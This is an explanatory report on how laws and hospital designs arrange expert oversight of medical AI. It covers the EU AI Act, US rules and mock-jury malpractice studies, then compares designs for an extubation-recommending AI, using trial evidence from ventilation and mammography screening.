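Laws on AI oversight mostly require that an expert either can overrule the AI or makes the final decision. They seldom require anyone to check whether the expert's overrides improve decisions. Malpractice law, under which patients can sue for careless treatment, may discourage overrides, because a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI may be more likely to lose in court.

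### The EU's AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the current text published by the European Commission, covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", and to stop the system safely. The design must also help them "remain aware" that people tend to over-rely on such systems.

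Under these rules, if an AI recommends removing the breathing tube from the man with pneumonia, his doctor must be able to leave it in. The developer must also have made the system's limits clear, for example that nobody had tested it on patients with brain injuries.

Hospitals have duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The nurses in SANDWICH who did not feel able to press doctors for a reason probably lacked that authority. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous.

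Neither article sets a standard for how well the overseer must perform. Article 14 states that oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, so a regulator could argue that a harmful veto defeats its purpose. But it warns about over-reliance without mentioning under-reliance, even though the Kenyan clinical officers' more common mistake was to disregard sound alerts. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a stricter test, which is whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. In its most demanding form, oversight must also limit the risks that overseers introduce.

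When an AI system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border control.

### When the European duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring and university admissions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most medical AI falls into the later group. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical device containing AI counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, and most such devices need this assessment.

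Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If a private hospital bought an extubation tool in early 2028 and nobody redesigned it, Article 14 might never apply to the tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

Medical AI may also come under different rules. The European Commission can already limit duties under the AI Act where medical device law gives equal protection. In December 2025 it proposed going further by making device law the main framework, with the AI Act playing only a limited role. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will vote on the reform of device law in December 2026.

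### Two American approaches

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check an AI's advice helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. Among other things, it must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

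The FDA's guidance on this law recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its advice, what data it is based on and how they validated it. The 2022 version treated software for urgent decisions as a device, because doctors making those decisions have no time to review the reasoning. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, but kept the condition about independent review. A program that displays a patient's breathing ratio beside the threshold of 105 might meet the conditions, but one that analyses the ventilator's pressure signals would not.

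For software that meets the conditions, the doctor's review partly replaces the FDA's. That is a lot to ask of the doctor, especially if the software learned its rule from patient records and doesn't show how it combines its inputs.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI in deciding whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny, delay or change care on those grounds. An AI tool may assist, but it must take into account the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Insurers must periodically review the tool's performance, but the law does not require a similar review of the people who check the tool's advice.

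The law requires that a clinician make any decision to refuse care, but not decisions to approve it. This makes sense if wrongly refusing care does more harm than wrongly approving it. A reviewer who wrongly reverses an AI's denial costs the insurer money, while one who wrongly upholds it may deprive the patient of a treatment. Article 14 does not distinguish between overriding a denial and overriding an approval.

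### How mock juries judge a doctor who overrules an AI

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, November 2026) describes experiments on how AI affects malpractice verdicts. In the main study, published in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists being sued, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing an abnormality in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the others, an AI had either found the problem or missed it, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

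| Brain-bleed case | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the chest case, 79% of participants sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so following an AI that was wrong carried much less legal risk than overruling one that was right. Bettelheim reports that participants who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI, too.

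Correct overrides don't offset this risk, because they injure no patient and so lead to no lawsuit. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and 90 are false alarms. A radiologist who dismisses those 90 gets no legal credit, but could be sued for dismissing any of the other ten. The legally safest response is to order more tests for all 100 patients, and Michael Bernstein, who led the study, worries that doctors will do this. That would cancel much of the benefit of having a person who can recognise false alarms.

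In intensive care, liability would probably discourage doctors from removing a breathing tube against the AI's advice more than from keeping one in, because a lawyer could prove the harm from removing a tube too early much more easily than the harm from a needless delay. This would add to doctors' existing caution. The mock-jury studies did not test such cases.

Reading the scan twice seems to help protect radiologists from liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, based on the same brain bleed. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% judged that he had failed in his duty to the patient. When he read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, 53% did. His conclusion was equally wrong both times, so the jurors were judging how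 careful he had been. However, a second reading takes time that a busy department may not have.

### When the AI's advice is unusual

A doctor who overrules an AI may also be departing from standard care, and the radiology studies can't separate the two. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) varied independently whether the doctor followed the AI and whether the care was standard. About 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

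In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German groups. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

| Who rated the decision | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose | Accepted unusual dose | Rejected unusual dose |
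|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who chose an unusual dose after the AI had recommended the standard one, going against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, whether the doctor followed that advice made little difference to the ratings, so a doctor who found it too risky could refuse it without much extra legal danger.

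Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the overall pattern held, but the drop suggests that one year's figures may not last. Participants were also rating a short written case. As Tobia and colleagues point out, jurors in a real American trial would hear from opposing experts, and most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

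The results still pose a problem for the kind of override that seems most useful. If a unit's protocol and its AI both recommend extubation, a doctor who keeps the tube in because of a weak cough goes against both. Recording the specific reason might help in court, because an expert witness could then assess it, but neither experiment tested this.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators worked with misleading instruments, and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over when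 the autopilot switched off.

Research on medical AI supports this. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who warned that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. They noted that people consistently hold doctors more liable than the companies that sell the AI, the hospitals that adopt it or the regulators. Gaube and colleagues add that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

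A right to override AI recommendations is not enough by itself. A doctor who has to approve 100 recommendations in an hour has 36 seconds for each. She can reject any of them, but she can't examine a patient or read a full chart in that time. If one of the recommendations she approves harms someone, the records will include a qualified doctor's approval.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Disclosure might help doctors even without protection from liability, since mock jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong.

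### Accuracy or accountability?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm even when lawmakers mean well. People often can't do what the policies expect of them, as the evidence on missed errors and bad overrides also suggests. The promise that a person will check each decision also makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool and to blame its frontline staff when something goes wrong.

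Green wants to move the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the tool is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned human oversight. The public could then review that case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises the argument of two American doctors, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, that clinicians should keep a role however accurate AI becomes. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and that patients often differ from the people in trials or want something the trials did not measure. Good medicine may therefore depart from the technically correct answer, and "someone must answer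 for that deviation."

Green's objection is partly about accuracy. If overseers introduce more mistakes than they correct, requiring them protects nobody. Researchers can test this, and the answer may change as the AI or the overseers improve. Parsons and Rodman are mainly concerned with accountability, which accuracy can't replace. An AI may be better than his doctor at predicting whether the man with pneumonia can breathe without the tube, which is a question of fact. But the choice between a tracheostomy and comfort care for a frail patient who has failed three extubations depends on what he wants, and even perfect forecasts of both outcomes wouldn't settle it.

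Parsons and Rodman also claim that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently. That is probably true, but the resulting decisions are not always better. The bail judges who grew stricter before elections also had to answer for their decisions, and fear of a lawsuit may push radiologists towards unnecessary scans. A liability shield would reduce that fear, but it would also reduce the personal stake that Parsons and Rodman consider essential.

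Accountability also doesn't require a veto over every recommendation. At Johns Hopkins, staff could start a breathing trial without a doctor's order, and the doctors who adopted the protocol could still answer for that rule. Parsons and Rodman do want clinicians to own individual treatment decisions, but they say clinicians truly own a decision only if they still reason about it. The doctor with 36 seconds per recommendation would fail both their test and Green's.

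## How should expert oversight of AI recommendations be arranged?

Suppose a hospital is about to adopt an AI that recommends extubation, the removal of a patient's breathing tube. Each morning the software estimates the chance that each patient who has passed a breathing trial would manage without the tube, and it recommends extubation if that chance is high enough. The hospital must decide who sees the recommendation, when they see it, and what happens if nobody responds. There are five main designs, which a hospital can combine. All of them let a doctor refuse the advice, as European law will require for most medical AI, but some depend much more than others on the doctor paying attention.

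The figures for this hospital are invented. Tests suggest that 95 of every 100 patients the AI recommends extubating will manage without the tube. As before, a needless day on the ventilator counts as one unit of harm and a failed extubation as nine.

### The AI prompts and the doctor decides

In the simplest design, the recommendation appears in the patient's chart, and the tube stays in until a doctor orders its removal. Nobody's authority changes, and a bad recommendation can harm a patient only if a doctor accepts it.

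But a prompt can't help a patient if the doctor ignores it. Emergency doctors opened the SHAKED system less often as their shifts went on, and the response can also vary between departments. Relias Media reports that in the year-long weaning programme run by 117 therapists, doctors ordered breathing trials more often on medical services (81%) than on surgical ones (63%).

Prompts worked better in Ely's trial, where an investigator also spoke to the doctor. The hospital could copy this by having a therapist deliver the AI's recommendation in person, though this would take staff time.

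A prompt suits a unit like the one at Johns Hopkins, which had enough doctors to check every patient. It also suits an AI that nobody has yet tested on local patients.

### The recommendation takes effect unless the doctor objects

Under a default, the AI might recommend extubation at nine o'clock, and a nurse and a therapist would remove the tube at eleven unless a doctor had objected and given a reason. If doctors judge patients the same way under both designs, the choice of design affects only patients whose doctor does nothing.

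| Extubations that fail | Harm of a failure, in needless days | Harm if 100 such patients wait | Harm if staff extubate all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 95 | 45 |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 150 |
| 20% | 9 | 80 | 180 |
| 20% | 3 | 80 | 60 |

The default does less harm when the share of failures is below the break-even point for overrides, 1 ÷ (1 + *c*), where *c* is now the harm of one failure, measured in needless days. The value of *c* differs between patients and can change from day to day. It is higher for a patient whose throat made the tube hard to insert the first time, and lower when the unit is full, because a needless day then also keeps another patient out of a bed.

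The choice matters more when staffing is short, because doctors respond to fewer recommendations. In the first row of the table, the default prevents half a unit of harm for each patient whose doctor does nothing. If doctors respond to 95 of every 100 recommendations, it prevents 2.5 units of harm per 100 recommendations, and if they respond to only 40, it prevents 30. But when doctors are scarce, it may also take longer to put a tube back in. The hospital could limit the default to hours when someone who can do that is present.

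The most relevant evidence on asking for reasons comes from a surgical intensive care unit in St Louis. *Improved Extubation Rates and Earlier Liberation from Mechanical Ventilation* (Robertson, Sona and colleagues, 2008) describes how the unit introduced a daily 30-minute breathing trial in July 2005. Nurses and therapists ran the trial and told the doctor the result. In the first eight weeks, patients passed 131 trials, but doctors removed the breathing tube after only 35 of them (27%).

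From January 2006, doctors had to record why they were keeping a patient on the ventilator after a passed breathing trial. In the last eight weeks of the study, at the same time of year as the first eight, they extubated patients after 42 of 101 passed trials (42%). Pierson reports in *Effects of a Mandatory Daily Spontaneous Breathing Trial on Ventilator Weaning* that median time on the ventilator fell from 5.0 days to 2.9. Reintubation rates were 6% and 8%.

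The unit had no comparison group, so requiring doctors to give reasons may not have caused the improvement. The breathing trial was new in July 2005, and doctors may have come to trust it with practice. The average number of passed trials per extubation fell from 3.7 to 2.4. At one trial a day, that would save a little over a day, but the median time on the ventilator fell by two days, so something else may have changed too. The reintubation rates are based on only a handful of patients and can't rule out a real increase. The tube also stayed in until a doctor ordered its removal, so the study tested requiring reasons without making removal the default.

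Doctors' written reasons for objecting can also reveal delays that a hospital could remove. In *Addition of a spontaneous awakening trial improves outcome* (Mann, Lupei and Weinert, 2008), patients who passed a breathing trial had a 36% chance of staying on the ventilator because of sedation. The chance was 10% when staff also paused sedation to let patients wake up. If doctors at the example hospital often objected because patients were drowsy, changing how the hospital sedates patients might help more than changing the AI.

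The software can make it easy or hard to object to a recommendation. *Implementing nudges to promote utilization of low tidal volume ventilation (INPUT)* describes two ways of encouraging doctors to order smaller ventilator breaths. In one, the order form is pre-filled with 6 millilitres per kilogram, which the doctor can change with one click. In the other, the form starts blank but rejects any figure above 6.5 until the doctor types a reason.

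Doctors should probably be able to object to an extubation with one click and give their reason later. A doctor who blocks an extubation needs to be right only one time in ten, so a long form could discourage objections worth making. A required reason can also become a formality. In the hospitals that paid doctors a bonus for breathing trials, staff recorded more patients as ineligible.

More general evidence is encouraging but weak. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reviewed 18 studies of 24 changes to hospital software, nine of which altered a default. Care improved with 19 of the 24 changes, but only one study had a low risk of bias. The changes mostly concerned which drugs, tests and scans clinicians ordered, and better ordering does not necessarily make patients healthier.

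A trial in primary care will test machine learning together with a requirement that clinicians give reasons for certain opioid orders. Under the protocol in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a model identifies patients at elevated risk of an overdose. Clinicians must give a reason before they start such a patient on an opioid, order a high dose, or combine an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative.

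The strongest objection to a default is that a patient's breathing tube could be removed because no doctor reviewed the case. If that patient died, the doctor who had not objected might be blamed for a decision she never made. A hospital that uses a default should therefore decide in advance who is responsible for extubations that no doctor reviewed.

### The AI stays out of cases it was not tested on

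An average can hide a group of patients for whom the AI does badly. Suppose the AI recommends extubating 100 patients, 20 of whom have a brain injury, and extubation fails in four of those 20 and four of the other 80. The overall failure rate is 8%, which is low enough to justify a default, but the rate among patients with brain injuries is 20%, which is far too high.

| If no doctor responds | Harm per 100 patients |
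|---|---|
| All 100 wait | 92 |
| Staff extubate all 100 | 72 |
| Staff extubate the 80, and the 20 with brain injuries wait | 52 |

The hospital can write such exclusions into the software before anyone uses it. A pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, did this. When a clinician prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, an alert summarised the guideline and asked for a justification, which other clinicians could read in the patient's record. If the clinician gave none, the software recorded that. The alert did not appear for patients with conditions such as heart failure or cirrhosis, which the guidelines did not cover. Since the software suppressed the alert for all these patients, the pilot can't show whether they were better off without it.

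Exclusions are easy to apply, but they work only if the patient's record is accurate. If nobody has recorded a patient's stroke, the software will not exclude him. Every exclusion also reduces the number of patients the AI can help.

Excluded patients are not necessarily safer with a doctor's unaided judgement. Patients with brain injuries are the obvious group to exclude, but Coplin's study and Manno's small trial suggest that doctors may wait too long with them. The hospital could keep a daily reminder to assess these patients and run the AI on them without showing doctors its recommendations. That would give the hospital some of the evidence it needs to decide whether to lift the exclusion.

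### The AI handles clear cases and passes on the rest

An exclusion treats everyone in a group alike. Learning to defer sorts cases one at a time, with a second model that chooses whether the AI or an expert should handle each of them. Developers train it on past cases that both the AI and experts have judged and for which they know the right answer. In effect, it passes a case to the expert when

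expected harm if the AI decides > expected harm if the expert decides + cost of the expert's time

Suppose the AI's decisions cause an average of 0.45 units of harm to alert patients with a strong cough, and a doctor's cause 0.40. If a review also takes doctor's time worth 0.1 units, the AI should handle these patients, because 0.45 is less than the doctor's total of 0.50. For drowsy patients, the figures might be 1.8 for the AI and 0.7 for the doctor, so the doctor should decide. The AI's uncertainty alone is not enough reason to pass a case to a doctor, because she may do no better, and the review would then only take up her time.

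*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested the idea on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help.

| Who judged the X-rays | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with the AI's opinion | 92.3% |
| Sorting between the AI and unaided radiologists | 92.0% |
| Sorting that could also send a radiologist the AI's opinion | 97.5% |

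Sorting helped only when the model also controlled whether the radiologist saw the AI's output. 97.5% was the best result from 40 combinations of model and input, but most of the others also beat 92.3%. The dataset was small, the researchers had to pool up to ten radiologists into a single hypothetical reader, and nobody used the system to treat patients.

The same study suggests that the sorting can be very simple. A version that used only the condition the reader was looking for, and no information about the patient, also reached 97.5%. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a written list of conditions to leave to the AI.

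Training data for the sorting model would be a problem for extubation. Every X-ray in the study came with a reference answer, but hospital records have none for patients who stayed on the ventilator, so the model could not learn whether the doctor or the AI had been right about them.

The Swedish MASAI study, the first randomised trial of AI in a breast screening programme, tested using an AI's scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each one. In one group of the trial, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

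*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results from the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women. The results include interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the detection rates from an earlier analysis.

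| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% less screen reading. Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in this way, according to Lund University.

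The result for interval cancers is reassuring, but it doesn't show that AI reduced them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a 12% reduction. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, just within the researchers' preset limit of a 20% increase.

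Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and others might never have done any harm. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

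In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram. A Spanish trial of 31,301 women, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested letting the AI alone clear low-risk mammograms. Two radiologists also read every woman's images in the usual way, so the researchers could compare the two strategies on the same women. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 64% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for the usual reading. But it also recalled about 15% more women for further tests, which exceeded the trial's limit.

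How much work the AI saves and how many cancers it misses both depend on where the hospital sets the cut-off. In an early simulation, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, clearing every mammogram that scored 5 or less would have reduced reading by 47% but missed 7% of the cancers. A cut-off of 2 would have reduced reading by 17% and missed 1% of the cancers.

The work is easier to divide in screening than in intensive care. Fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so most mammograms are safe to set aside. By contrast, about one in ten patients who pass a breathing trial and have the tube removed need it put back. The closest equivalent to MASAI would be for one doctor to review patients with a very high predicted chance of success and for two to review the others. This would save time only where two doctors now review everyone.

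Passing a case to a doctor can also change the doctor's decision. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. An AI estimated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some clinicians, the software hid the AI's wrong estimates and showed the message "the model defers to you". The results below cover the AI's wrong estimates, along with a few correct ones that the researchers hid to make the test more realistic.

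| | No AI | Wrong estimate shown | Estimate hidden, with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong estimates prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians had confirmed that the message expressed no opinion, but some may have taken it to mean that the patient did not have the condition. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may have helped, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. In the example hospital, a doctor might take the lack of output from the AI as a warning and leave the tube in.

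Sometimes the AI could ask for a missing fact instead of passing the case to an expert. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gives medical language models this third option. It cites evidence that a model can be good at diagnosis but poor at judging when to abstain. The extubation AI could ask a nurse to rate the patient's cough, which would take far less time than a doctor's review and supply a fact that many records lack.

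### The doctor records a judgement before seeing the advice

In the fifth design, the doctor examines the patient and records "extubate" or "wait" before the software displays its recommendation. If the doctor's decision and the recommendation match, staff act on the decision. If they differ, the doctor can think again or ask a colleague.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening study, used a similar arrangement. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had noticed anything. This worked better than conventional reading. However, the improvement doesn't show that hiding the AI's result helped, because the AI also served as a third reader.

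There is little direct evidence on whether experts should form a view before or after seeing the AI's recommendation. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians did about equally well whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* favours forming a view first but notes that nobody has shown this improves patients' outcomes. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, so doctors have a legal reason to work this way even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

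The first judgement is also useful as data. Suppose doctors record "wait" for 30 patients, see that the AI recommends extubating them, and change their minds about 20. If 19 of the 20 manage without the tube, the doctors' first judgements of those patients were too cautious. Without a record of those judgements, the doctors would seem to have agreed with the AI from the start. The result is weaker evidence about the ten patients who stayed on the ventilator, because the doctors were probably more certain that those patients should wait.

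This design takes the most time because a doctor has to assess every patient in full. At ten minutes each, six patients would take an hour. A busy doctor might click "wait" just to see the AI's answer, or become attached to an opinion once it is on record.

Hiding the AI's advice until the doctor acts could also remove the benefit of a prompt. The software could instead prompt the doctor to assess every patient who has passed a breathing trial, without revealing which ones the AI would extubate. If a unit has too few doctors to do these assessments, the hospital could require them only for a random sample of patients and use the sample to compare the doctors with the AI.

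### What the hospital should monitor

A doctor treating individual patients can't easily notice a slow decline in the AI's accuracy. Gaube and colleagues recommend separate layers of oversight, in which some people correct individual outputs while others look for patterns across many cases and have the power to get the system changed. The second group would need at least the following records.

| What to record | What should prompt an investigation |
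|---|---|
| Outcomes when doctors accept the advice | More patients need the tube back than the tests predicted |
| Outcomes and reasons when doctors override it | The same reason keeps recurring, or similar patients do well without the tube |
| Changes in the patients or the model | The AI's scores shift, or the supplier installs a new version |
| Time per review | Doctors spend a few seconds on every patient, however difficult |
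| Staff workload | Nurses or therapists stay late or skip other tasks to keep up |

Outcomes take time to accumulate. Suppose the hospital stops using a default if ten or more of any 100 extubations fail. If the true failure rate is still 5%, the hospital has about a 3% chance of stopping unnecessarily after 100 patients. But if the rate has doubled to 10%, it has a 45% chance of not stopping. Hospitals that use the same AI could detect a problem sooner by pooling their results.

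A system that did well in tests can need adjusting as soon as it is used on new patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service, where it caught more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed so much from the old that they had to reset the AI's cut-off.

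An update can have the same effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one AI on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. In MASAI, which used the older version, a second radiologist read the mammograms that got the top score. A clinic that installed the new version and kept the same cut-off could change which women got two readers without anyone deciding to. The example hospital should therefore run each new version alongside the old one, without using the new scores in care, before switching.

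Doctors' reliance on the AI also changes. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which an AI's early mistakes led people to rely on it too little later. Two failed extubations in the first week could lead to months of unnecessary objections, even if the AI is as accurate as its tests suggested. The hospital could spot this by checking whether objections rise while the failure rate stays the same, although objections would also rise if doctors were getting better at identifying patients likely to fail extubation.

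Monitoring also takes staff time, and it isn't clear how best to use that time. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *Behavioral Economic and Staffing Strategies to Increase Adoption of the ABCDEF Bundle* describes a trial on the related question of how to help staff follow a set of recommended daily care steps. The trial covers 12 intensive care units and about 8,100 ventilated patients. Half the units get a screen that shows how well they are following the steps, and the other half get a nurse whose job is to help them follow the steps.
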